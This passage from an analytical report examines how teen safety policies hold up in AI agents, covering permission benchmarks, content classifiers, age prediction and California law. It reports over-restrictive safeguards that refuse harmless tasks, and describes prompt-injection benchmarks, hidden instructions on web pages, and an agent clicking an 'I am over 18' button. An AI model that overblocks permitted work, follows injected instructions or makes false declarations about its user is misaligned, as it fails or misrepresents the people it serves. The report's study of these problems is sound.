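| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.878 | 0.755 | 0.767 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.653 | 0.612 | 0.467 | 0.433 |

The loss in task completion ranged from zero to 17 percentage points, but it was far larger when the rules were applied to unfamiliar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but DeepSeek completed only 10 per cent of the tasks, down from 77 per cent without a defence.

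A company that adds a feature to teen accounts faces the same choice. Its software can either allow or block whatever no rule covers. Until somebody writes the rules, allowing it may cause leaks, and blocking it may deny teenagers most of the feature. Blocking seems clearly better for payments or contact with strangers. For homework help, a temporary leak might do less harm than a tool that refuses nine tasks in ten.

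A larger gap between these tests and a teenager's account is that ActGov trusts the user's request and takes its first layer of permissions from it. If the girl asks for tickets, paying for them becomes part of the task. Ji and colleagues likewise define an attack as an action beyond what the user's request requires, so a purchase she asked for would not count. Both systems protect users from outsiders, but a teen policy also has to limit what the user herself can ask for. The same machinery could do that if her policy were among the rules that no request can change, but the near-zero attack rates don't show how often a determined 14-year-old would get through. Harness-MU's tests are closer to her case because the users themselves were trying to get past the limits.

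### Rules about content

Software can block a payment exactly, because a payment either happens or it doesn't. A few content rules are nearly as simple to enforce. If a venue's listing includes a minimum age, code can compare it with the girl's age. A lookup in a ratings database could also have caught many of the adult-rated series that models recommended to teenagers in the tests by Misra and colleagues. But no database records which diets, dares or drawings are suitable for a 14-year-old, so software outside the model needs a classifier, which can also misjudge them.

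OpenAI offers a classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, that can at least apply the same written rule across products. Anyone can download and run it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a written policy and the content to judge, then returns a label and its reasoning. A company could use the same page of teen policy to check chat replies, search results and messages from another agent, and change the rule everywhere by editing the page. Older classifiers have to be retrained when the policy changes, because they learn from thousands of labelled examples and never receive the policy itself.

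In March 2026 OpenAI added a set of teen policies written for this purpose, covering six areas (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Four of them (violence, body image, risky challenges and roleplay) match the content limits on ChatGPT's own teen accounts. The other two are explicit sexual material and products or services with a minimum age.

The policies also work with other reasoning models. OpenAI released them while facing lawsuits from the families of young people who had died after long interactions with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*. OpenAI calls them a starting point, not a guarantee, and left out some of its internal policies. They also barely cover the assistant's relationship with the user. One of the outside groups that advised on them, everyone.ai, wrote a separate policy on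 exclusivity and overreliance.

A policy that moves easily between products is useful only if the classifier applies it well. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version did so for 46.3 per cent of the texts, and the smaller version for 43.6 per cent. This measure is harsh, because a classifier that judged each of six policies correctly 88 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 46 per cent of the time. The measure still matters for teen accounts, where several content rules apply at once.

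Results on single categories look better but vary widely. *BELLS-O* (2026), an independent comparison of such systems, found that the smaller version detected 71 to 99 per cent of harmful replies, depending on the type of harm, and 81 per cent in the sexual category. It used general harm categories, not OpenAI's teen policies. Results were worse in the nearest evidence on young people, a 2025 study of their conversations with AI. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reports that the best moderation system in that study missed about one in three risky exchanges.

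A classifier that works well on one kind of problem can do badly on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used content classifier from Meta. It flagged 85 per cent of violations in a curated set but only 54 per cent of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, and it blocked about one in ten harmless cases on both. Supplying a new policy at run time doesn't fully solve this. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used the rules of the social network Bluesky to test safety models designed to adapt to new policies. They caught most violations but flagged too many harmless posts, which would make a teen account too restrictive.

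The checks also take time and computing power. OpenAI recommends a dedicated classifier for complex risks if a company can afford to train one, and warns that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow to run on everything. In some recent launches, OpenAI's internal version used up to 16 per cent of total computing power. Some designs are faster. *Jev-Guard* (2026), for example, checks an agent's action against an editable tree of policies in about a quarter of a second, but it too is weaker on content, judging 85 per cent of those records correctly, compared with 92 per cent overall. Gpt-oss-safeguard also reads only text, so it cannot judge the girl's poster.

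A company that used one strict classifier for everyone would not need to know who the user is, but it would serve adults worse. *YouthSafe* (2025) presents a classifier built for young people's conversations and warns that it could be too sensitive for adults. A company therefore needs to match the classifier, or at least the policy, to the user.

*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes that idea furthest by writing new safety criteria for each user and request. A Profile Miner uses the chat history to fill in a profile of the user's age, health, occupation, personality and mood. An Input Guard combines the profile with the request, scores the risk from 0 to 100, and lists what the agent must avoid, what it must do and how it may use its tools. A Plan Monitor checks the agent's plan against that list and can require a new one. A Tool Firewall enforces the tool-use limits on each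 call, and a Response Guard edits or blocks the final text.

Wu and colleagues tested this on about 2,900 requests where the right decision depends on the user. PSG-Agent decided correctly 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for Llama Guard 3, which applies the same categories to everyone. Of PSG-Agent's refusals, 94 per cent were correct, but it refused only 62 per cent of the requests it should have. Panels of judge models rated its answers helpful 82 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent without the Plan Monitor.

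Some of the benchmark's correct answers are questionable. In one case, the answer marked correct is to refuse to book a flu vaccination for a woman with a history of severe allergic reactions. Booking the appointment and telling the clinic about her history seems better. The Profile Miner is also a weak basis for a teen policy, since it got age, gender and marital status right only 68 per cent of the time. A company that already has an age on the account should pass that to the Input Guard instead of guessing from the chat.

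### Duties

An agent with no permissions satisfies the inheritance rule, because the empty set is a subset of every set, but it fails every duty. Permissions define what an agent may do and cannot require it to do anything.

Software can still enforce some duties if they are tied to an action. ChatGPT is supposed to warn a teenager before she uploads a private image, and a rule like those in ActGov's third layer could block the upload until the warning has appeared. Code can also check replies for required features. In a second set of tests, Harness-MU checked for features such as a closing phrase or a minimum length, and sent failures back for revision. When the users' instructions were compatible, GPT-4.1 nano followed 91 per cent of them under Harness-MU, compared with 42 per cent as a single shared agent. A similar check could require a helpline number once something had flagged the conversation.

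Raising that flag is the hard part, because it takes a classifier that can recognise distress. Least privilege can make matters worse. The ticket agent in the example is only allowed to hold tickets, so if the girl typed something alarming into the booking notes, it would have no permission to alert anyone. Permissions can safely shrink at every hop, but any agent that reads her words must still carry the duties owed to her, or at least be able to pass those words to an agent that does.

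## The case for keeping protected users out of some features

Models and classifiers both miss things, and few outsiders have measured how often in voice, images and group chats. Some child-safety advocates therefore put the burden of proof on the company. They argue that if OpenAI cannot show that its teen protections work in voice chat, the girl planning her concert trip should not have access to it. Blocking voice chat keeps prohibited content from reaching her through it, even if the classifier is weak and she is persistent.

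Keeping a protected user out of a feature means removing an action from A(u), in the notation of the inheritance rule, and software can enforce that exactly. If her account cannot make images, nobody has to decide how thin a figure on her poster may be, but she also doesn't get a poster.

### The call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT

In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute applied this reasoning to a whole product. It rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and asked OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent tests confirm that the teen safety features work as announced. Many of the limits had held in the Institute's tests. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not supply self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. But the Institute weighs the severity and likelihood of each harm instead of averaging its scores, so a failed duty in a crisis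 can outweigh many limits that worked.

Psychiatrists advising the Institute picked out 201 test prompts that called for a crisis resource. After the new teen mode launched in August, ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94 per cent of its replies to these prompts, and pointed to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource in 74 per cent. It pointed to a hotline in only 23 per cent, down from 33 per cent before the launch. The underlying model may also have changed in between, so the teen mode did not necessarily cause the drop.

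The parental alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told the Institute that alerts can start only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts.

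Some of the test accounts had passed that mark and others had not, but the Institute did not say how many. The complete absence of alerts is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems. Still, OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft. Until then, a parent who linked accounts after a worrying evening probably did not know that the alerts were not yet working.

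The Institute also worries that parents may put too much trust in safeguards that often fail. If parents then watch less closely, an unreliable safeguard could be worse than blocking the feature. This is plausible, but the Institute tested ChatGPT and did not study how parents behave.

Its demand is conditional. Two months earlier, its staff had welcomed the idea of a teen product. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky called separate, age-appropriate experiences the right direction and asked for evidence that this one worked. Other reactions to the launch were mixed. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for a safer internet for children, objected that nothing held OpenAI to its promises. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who studies eating disorders, favoured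 the new alerts because involving the family is one of the most effective treatments for adolescents. Everyone Engadget interviewed wanted extensive independent testing before anybody recommended the product to families.

### What companies have closed

Anthropic closes its whole consumer product to minors, requiring Claude users to be at least 18, or older where the local age of consent for using such services is higher. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and share them with developers, and the Claude app blocks anyone the store has identified as under 18. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has also allowed it to ask consumer users to verify their age or identity, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reported.

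Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate guidelines for products serving minors, so a 14-year-old may still use Claude through another company's homework app despite the age limit. That company then has to keep her protections in force.

Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It kept other activities open to them, such as making stories and videos with the characters.

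Meta first planned to leave the choice to parents. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that parents would be able to block individual AI characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them. On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would instead suspend all teenagers' access to the characters across its apps until a new version with parental controls was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026). Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026) reported that Meta gave no date for the new version, which was to stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*.

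Teenagers kept the general Meta AI assistant throughout, and the October plan gave parents no way to turn it off. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, that parents would be able to see the topics their children raise with the assistant, but not the conversations.

Unlike many risky uses, characters are a distinct part of the app, so they are fairly easy to remove. In an assessment of chatbots as a source of mental health support, Common Sense Media told AI companies to fix the problems it found or disable that use for teenagers. But a girl can mention wanting to die in the middle of a chat about algebra. Disabling mental health support would require a classifier to spot such messages, and a reply that only refused to discuss them would not meet the duty to direct her to help.

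### What the New Mexico court ordered

New Mexico sued Meta over harm to young people on its platforms. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the state's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment*, 2026). Under the order, adults may not use the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor either. The order does not bar teenagers from using chatbots.

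Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed surprise that they also misused its chatbots. The judge found that such misuse was to be expected. On that reasoning, a company cannot defend a leak on the grounds that the teenager misused the product.

The order requires a result but lets Meta choose the method. Meta could achieve it by removing chatbots from teen accounts. If Meta keeps them, its model or its filters have to recognise romance, which is difficult. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT kept its boundary when a tester wrote "I want to kiss you", but answered as the tester's partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?"

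The measures' practical effect is uncertain. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that they cover only young people in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that the company plans to appeal. The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### Off by default, or on until a parent objects

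A switch left to the parent can start in either position. The difference matters most in families where nobody touches it.

| Design | What a family that does nothing gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to all teenagers | No feature | Meta's AI characters, under the January 2026 suspension |
| Off until a parent agrees | No feature | Visible "like" counts on teen accounts, under the New Mexico order |
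| On until a parent objects | The feature | Voice Mode and image generation in ChatGPT |
| On, with no parental switch | The feature | The Meta AI assistant, under Meta's October 2025 plan |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of teenagers link their accounts to a parent's and a quarter of those parents turn off image generation. Turning it off then protects 5 per cent of teenagers. If image generation were off by default and the same share of parents turned it on, which takes them the same amount of work, 95 per cent of teenagers would be without it.

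The number of parents and teenagers who have linked ChatGPT accounts does not seem to be public. Torney and Radesky asked for it in August, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered. Advocates have offered judgements about parental controls, but without figures. Torney and Radesky believe, mainly from experience with social media, that the controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Golin told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find.

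The evidence that the tools are poor is stronger. The same article says the Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 either did not work as described or were difficult to use. Low use would therefore be unsurprising. Teenagers can also turn off ChatGPT's parental controls by unlinking their account from their parent's.

Golin prefers a design that starts with the most protective setting, such as a built-in time limit, and lets a parent loosen it. The New Mexico court took this approach for several features. For example, teen accounts on Instagram must start private, and a teenager needs either a parent's consent or proof of being legally independent to change that. The order also caps use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, with no mention of a parental override.

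Protective defaults disadvantage teenagers whose parents are absent or uninterested, because nobody will turn features on for them. The Institute suggested that OpenAI might make linking to a parent's account compulsory, which would shut those teenagers out of ChatGPT altogether. Keeping them out seems reasonable for a feature such as payments, but it is harder to justify for study help, which may matter most to a teenager who gets little of it at home.

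### What a closed feature costs

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood with keeping an earlier generation off the internet, and argues that it would leave them less prepared. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Those categories are so broad that almost any question would count, and the figure doesn't measure how much the teenagers learn. The argument has some force against a ban on the whole product, but much less against closing the cloud browser to a 14-year-old who can still ask questions about schoolwork.

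A more serious objection is that some teenagers will move to an adult account, where none of the teen protections apply. Moving is easy because users enter their own age when they sign up for ChatGPT, and the Institute's testers never had to prove theirs.

Whether a closure still reduces harm depends on how many move and how well the teen protections had been working. Let h(T) be the average harm to a teenager using the protected version, h(A) the average harm on an adult account, and f the share who move when the company closes the protected version. If the others simply stop, closing it reduces total harm only when:

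f < h(T) / h(A)

If the protections prevent half the harm, closing helps as long as fewer than half the teenagers move. If they prevent nine-tenths of it, closing backfires when more than one in ten move. The Institute's demand therefore makes most sense if ChatGPT's teen protections are as poor as it believes, and improving them would weaken the case for closure. The formula leaves out the benefits of use. It also treats those who move as typical, although teenagers who go to that trouble may be the heaviest users and most at risk.

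Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for a chatbot. The nearest figure comes from social media in Australia, where platforms have to enforce a minimum age. Meta had recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts there belonging to under-16s, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). This shows that a company can enforce an age limit on a large scale, but we can't tell from the figure how many of those users opened new accounts or moved to other platforms.

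Judge Biedscheid rejected the state's strictest proposals for checking the ages of the youngest users, partly because he expected barriers on Meta alone to push many people to other platforms. Meta seems to share the concern about acting alone. Its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), which announced a deal with 51 attorneys general on 26 August, calls in its title for TikTok and YouTube to join.

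Closing features also creates continuing work, because each product needs its own decision. On the same day in October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT a high risk for teenagers and OpenAI's video app Sora an unacceptable one. Products also change faster than anyone can assess them. If a company had barred teenagers from the Atlas browser by name, the rule would have stopped covering its browsing functions when they moved to another app. Restricting actions, such as "visit websites" or "generate video", would avoid that. It would also help with delegation, since a girl without access to an image generator could otherwise ask an agent to use one on another website.

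A company can withhold a feature only from accounts it has identified as belonging to minors. The Institute proposes treating everyone as underage until they prove otherwise, which would make it much harder for minors to escape to an adult account but would require every adult to verify their age. The New Mexico order is narrower. If Meta believes a user is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat them as under 18 until they verify their age.

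## Can the system tell which user is protected?

A payment check, a closed image generator and a model trained on teen rules all depend on the system knowing that this user is 14. If her account lists her as an adult, each can work as designed and still not protect her. Companies have four main ways to learn a user's age: ask the user, predict it from behaviour, check a face or document, or take a signal from the device.

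### A typed birth date and a prediction

Declared age works well for teenagers who tell the truth. A user who claims to be 15 is probably a minor, because few adults have a reason to say that. A stated age of 19 is much weaker evidence of being an adult, because a 14-year-old who wants the adult version only has to type a different birth year.

Age prediction is meant to catch the ones who do. OpenAI had started rolling it out on ChatGPT's consumer plans by December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the account's age, the times of day the user is typically active, changes in usage over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation.

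Each of these clues is weak. An account that goes quiet during school hours and asks about algebra at four in the afternoon looks like a teenager's, but it could belong to a parent who helps with homework. Collecting more data would help, but it would reduce privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* says that predicting age from behaviour comes close to surveillance, but that collecting less data can make the prediction less accurate and leave younger teenagers undetected.

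If the system predicts that an eligible account belongs to a minor, it moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, regardless of the birth date the user gave. A user who had the adult version before the move gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. The prediction can change later.

Some adults have been put in the teen version by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints during the global rollout, including from people who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. It is unclear how often adults are misclassified. The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that OpenAI has not published the safety data on individual features that outsiders would need to check its claims.

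### Selfies and identity documents

An adult in that position can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If the user submits an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. If a new prediction moves adults out of the adult version, they can verify their age at any time, but the option is not available on every account.

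A selfie check is also a prediction, and it is least reliable for users near 18, because many 17-year-olds look 18. A document is stronger evidence, but some adults have no suitable ID or won't upload it. Both methods also establish only who was in front of the camera at the time of the check. If the girl's adult cousin used his own face for the selfie, her account could be treated as an adult's. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This spares adults from being flagged again, but it also removes the system that might have detected that the cousin took the check for her.

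The system can also mistake a teenager for an adult. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that when the company identifies a teen account's holder as an adult, it gives the teenager and any linked parent about a week's notice before removing the teen protections and ending the parental link. The mother of a 16-year-old girl misidentified this way probably knows her daughter's age better than any predictor does, but cannot verify it for her. Only the girl can do that, and she may not want to once she learns that her limits are about to be removed.

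### Who gets the adult version when OpenAI is unsure?

In *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025), OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. Adults could then prove their age to unlock the adult experience. OpenAI repeated the promise in December, when it published the Under-18 Principles.

In its January 2026 post on age prediction, OpenAI kept the condition but changed the result to "a safer experience", which need not be the full teen version. Its later chart comparing adult and teen protections lists the adult experience as the default for adults and the teen experience as the default for teens, but has no entry for people whose age is uncertain.

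In October, OpenAI said that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get added content protections that are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). So a new user who claims to be 19 seems to start with something close to the adult version. The 2025 wording implied the teen version, since a new account with only a typed birth date is a fairly clear case of incomplete information. OpenAI may always have meant the promise to apply only after the predictor had run and given an uncertain result. Either way, the default in practice appears to be weaker than most readers of the promise would have assumed.

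Other companies have put more of the burden on adults. YouTube shows age-restricted videos only to users it has inferred or verified are over 18. Vice's *Discord Will Soon Assume You’re a Teenager Unless You Verify Your Age* reported that Discord, a chat platform, planned to give everyone a teen-appropriate version unless its system had confidently classified them as adults. Discord said its predictor would use account age, device signals and broad activity patterns, but not the content of messages.

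### Thirteen in the chat, nineteen on the account

The most direct outside test of ChatGPT's age prediction lasted seven days. Youth AI Safety Institute testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and said they were 13. They sent about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours.

The testers asked ChatGPT about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, clubs and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing their parents for permission and lifts. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age, but the accounts never moved to the teen experience. The testers saw no extra safeguards, feature limits or request to verify their age.

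OpenAI told Fried that the system deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting what a user says, and that it can need up to two weeks. The test lasted one week, so it shows that a week of strong hints was not enough, but not that prediction would never have caught these accounts. The system may also have classified the testers' behaviour as atypical, since few 13-year-olds open that many new chats in a week.

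The two sides also disagree about what protected the accounts in the meantime. OpenAI says that interim content protections apply, whereas the Institute saw none. Both could be right, because questions about lockers and summer camps would rarely set off a content safeguard. A fairer test would run for at least a month and include requests that the adult, interim and teen versions should each handle differently. (The Institute's parent, Common Sense Media, receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, according to ABC News.)

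ChatGPT had the user's age in the conversation, but the account still had the age given at sign-up. For policy inheritance, this mismatch matters more than the delay. The model writes its replies from the conversation, but settings, parental alerts and feature limits depend on the account, and other agents would probably check the account too.

Suppose the girl planning her concert trip has an account registered to a 19-year-old. The inheritance rule limits each agent to A(u), the set of actions that user u's policy allows. Here the software would look up an adult's policy and pass adult permissions to the planner, the venue finder and the ticket agent, even if every hand-off worked. The assistant could write "since you're 13, check with your parents first" while the ticket agent charged a card.

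Some separation between the chat and the account is deliberate. Harness-MU takes each user's permissions from an organisation's records, so typing "I'm the manager" changes nothing, but neither would typing "I'm 13". Believing a false claim to be the manager gives someone access they shouldn't have, while believing a false claim to be 13 only restricts them. A system could therefore let what someone says in a chat tighten a policy but not loosen it.

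It would still need some care, because people write stories with 13-year-old narrators, paste in their children's messages and make jokes. A web page could also falsely claim that the user is a child. Any of these might cause an adult to lose a feature halfway through a task. A sensible compromise would be to apply teen limits for the rest of the conversation, pass them to any agent it starts, and send the account for an early age check, so that a mistake would inconvenience an adult for only one conversation.

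For now, an age-aware reply is not a reliable sign that the protections are on, though the Institute warns that parents may take it as one. Families can check the Age entry in the account settings, where ChatGPT shows whether it treats the account holder as under 18.

### What prediction errors add up to

This example uses invented figures, not measurements of ChatGPT. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Its system catches 80 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults, so it misses 20 minors and restricts 45 adults. Adults hold 36 per cent of the 125 flagged accounts, even though the system correctly classifies 95 per cent of adults.

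The company can identify more minors by acting on weaker evidence, but it will also flag more adults as minors. The second row below shows one such setting. In the third row, everyone gets the teen version until they prove their age.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 20 | 45 | 36% |
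| Catches 95% of minors, flags 20% of adults | 5 | 180 | 65% |
| Teen version for everyone at first | 0 | 900 | 90% |

If nine in ten of the restricted adults then verified their age, about 40 people would have to hand over a selfie or ID under the first setting and 810 under the third. The third setting would still leave 90 adults restricted. It would also miss minors again once some of them passed the check with a relative's help.

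The share of users who are minors matters as much as the quality of the predictor. On a tax service where only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, the first setting would flag 16 of the minors and 49 adults, so about three in four flags would be wrong. False flags would do more damage in group chats, where one person's restrictions may apply to everyone.

A system can also reach a catch rate of 80 per cent while predicting age poorly. Suppose 60 of the 100 minors typed their real age at sign-up. The system gets those right without predicting anything, so it needs to find only 20 of the 40 who lied to reach 80 per cent. Anyone publishing such a figure should also give the rate for minors who registered as adults and say how long detection took, because a minor caught on day 14 has already had two weeks without the full teen protections.

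### An age signal from the device

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, will add a signal that does not depend on what a user tells each app. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Alajaji (2026) confirmed in November in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*.

When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask the account holder for the birth date or age of the person who will use it, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. California's *AB 1043* defines an account holder as an adult or the parent or guardian of a user under 18. So the girl's mother would normally enter the girl's age, which should make it more reliable than an age the girl gives to an app.

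The operating system then turns the age into one of four brackets. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) notes that lawmakers matched these to the state's existing privacy law:

- under 13
- 13 to 15
- 16 or 17
- 18 or over

An app's developer must request the signal when the user downloads and launches the app. The operating system sends the user's age bracket, not the birth date. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the operating system may send only the minimum information necessary, and a developer who receives the signal is deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age range. The developer could not ignore a "13 to 15" bracket just because the user had typed 19 at sign-up.

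AB 1043's age brackets are finer than any ChatGPT currently seems to use. When the Institute compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, it detected no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. AB 1043 would give OpenAI a better basis for treating the two ages differently, but it does not by itself require a different chatbot for each.

One of the signal's two large gaps is that nobody checks the age entered at setup. A teenager who sets up her own phone could enter an adult's age once, and the phone would then send every app a signal that she is an adult. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* contrasts this self-reported model with laws in Utah and Texas, which have stricter requirements for age verification and parental consent.

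The other gap is that AB 1043 does not require the signal to reach websites. Free Speech Coalition's *California AB 1043*, a summary by a trade group for the adult industry, notes that lawmakers removed that requirement. The girl's bracket would therefore reach the ChatGPT app on her phone but might not reach ChatGPT in a browser on the same phone. OpenAI could apply the same policy in both places by saving the bracket to her account. If it checked the bracket only in the app, she could avoid the policy by using the browser.

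A follow-up bill, AB 1856, might have narrowed that gap, but lawmakers dropped the language extending the age checks to web browsing, as Alajaji reported in July in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (2026). Alajaji, who writes for the digital rights group EFF, welcomed the change because the language threatened users' speech, privacy and security. The Assembly later approved the amended bill by 69 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026). The bill also exempts Linux and other open-source software, according to TechSpot's *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law*, so some devices need not send a signal.

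Fines under AB 1043 can reach $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so developers have a strong reason to request the age signal. Under the law, the app receives an age bracket from the device, but it still has to turn that bracket into a policy and pass the policy to the agents it uses.

### When does a company know that a user is a minor?

California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law that took effect at the start of 2026, adds duties for any user the operator "knows" is a minor. The operator must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for them. The law doesn't define "knows" or require operators to find out everyone's age. The word most naturally means actual knowledge, which is harder to prove than that the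 operator "should have known".

A declared age of 15 would presumably count as knowledge, and so would a document with a birth date on it. A prediction is less clear, since a 60 per cent chance that a user is a teenager is grounds for suspicion rather than knowledge. A company that moves the account to a teen version because of that prediction would probably find it awkward to deny knowledge afterwards.

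The age-19 test is even harder. The testers' stated age was in OpenAI's systems and affected ChatGPT's replies, so one could argue that the company knew. But perhaps no employee ever read the chats, and a typed age can be false. The wording of SB 243 does not settle the question.

AB 1043 should make some cases easier, because a chatbot company that has received an under-18 bracket would struggle to argue that it did not know the user was a minor. As signed in 2025, the law also requires developers to treat the bracket as the main indicator of age unless they have "clear and convincing" information that it is wrong. It is unclear whether a week of chats about middle school would meet that test.

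A knowledge standard lets a company reduce its duties by learning less about its users. A newer California law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, removes much of that advantage. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An operator that doesn't know a user's age must therefore apply the stricter rules, much as OpenAI's 2025 promise would have required. The law will probably lead to more age checks for adults, or to more over-restriction at companies that choose not to check.

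### Shared devices and borrowed accounts

Even a correct age signal can describe someone other than the person typing. An account's birth date is that of whoever registered it, and an age prediction reflects everyone who has used the account. Under AB 1043, the age bracket depends on the age of the device's primary user, according to BillTrack50's *AB1043*.

The next table shows four cases involving the girl and her mother, assuming AB 1043 is in force and both use the ChatGPT app.

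| Who is typing | Account | Device signal | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl, on her mother's phone | Her own teen account | 18 or over | Teen protections, if the stricter signal wins |
| The girl, on her own phone | Registered to a 19-year-old | 13 to 15 | Teen protections, if the app acts on the bracket |
| Her mother, on the girl's tablet | Her own adult account | 13 to 15 | Over-restriction, if the stricter signal wins |
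| The girl, on her mother's phone | Her mother's verified account | 18 or over | The adult version |

The second case is the one the Institute tested, and the device signal could solve it on the first day if the girl's mother had entered the right age. Taking the stricter of the two signals also handles the first case, but annoys the mother in the third. She could avoid that with her own profile on the tablet, if the operating system kept a separate age for each profile.

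No stored signal helps in the fourth case. The account and the phone both correctly describe the mother, and OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on an account whose holder has verified their age. An unverified family account is little better, because the predictor might process work emails in the morning and algebra in the evening. Any age category it chose would be wrong for one of the people using the account.

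The only clue left is the conversation itself, which is a good reason to let a chat tighten its own limits but not reclassify the whole account. If the girl borrows her mother's phone and says that she is 14, the assistant should apply teen limits to that chat and to any agents it starts, but her mother's account should remain an adult account.

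## Does the rule survive web browsing and delegation to other agents?

Suppose OpenAI has correctly identified the girl as 14. She types "find me a gig in Leeds on Saturday and sort out a ticket". Her safety policy has to apply while an agent searches the web, reads several pages, writes a summary and buys the ticket. The policy can stop being applied at any of these steps, even though her account has the correct age.

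### From the search box to the checkout

The agent first turns her message into a query such as "gigs Leeds Saturday under £40". The query doesn't mention her age, so the search engine will probably return the same results it would give anyone. The model could add "all ages", but that depends on its judgement. It would be more dependable for the harness to filter the results of every search from a teen account. OpenAI's Atlas browser had Safe Search on by default for teenagers, to hide explicit links in search results. A filter like that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it covers little. It would remove a pornographic site but leave in a club night for over-18s or a forum about crash diets.

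Next the agent opens some of the results. Many sites' only protection for minors is a button marked "I am over 18". The girl would know she was lying if she clicked it, but an agent may click it just to reach the listings. To prevent this, either the model needs her age in its context or the harness must forbid the agent from making declarations about the user. Instructions hidden on a page are another risk, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that its safeguards would not stop every such attack.

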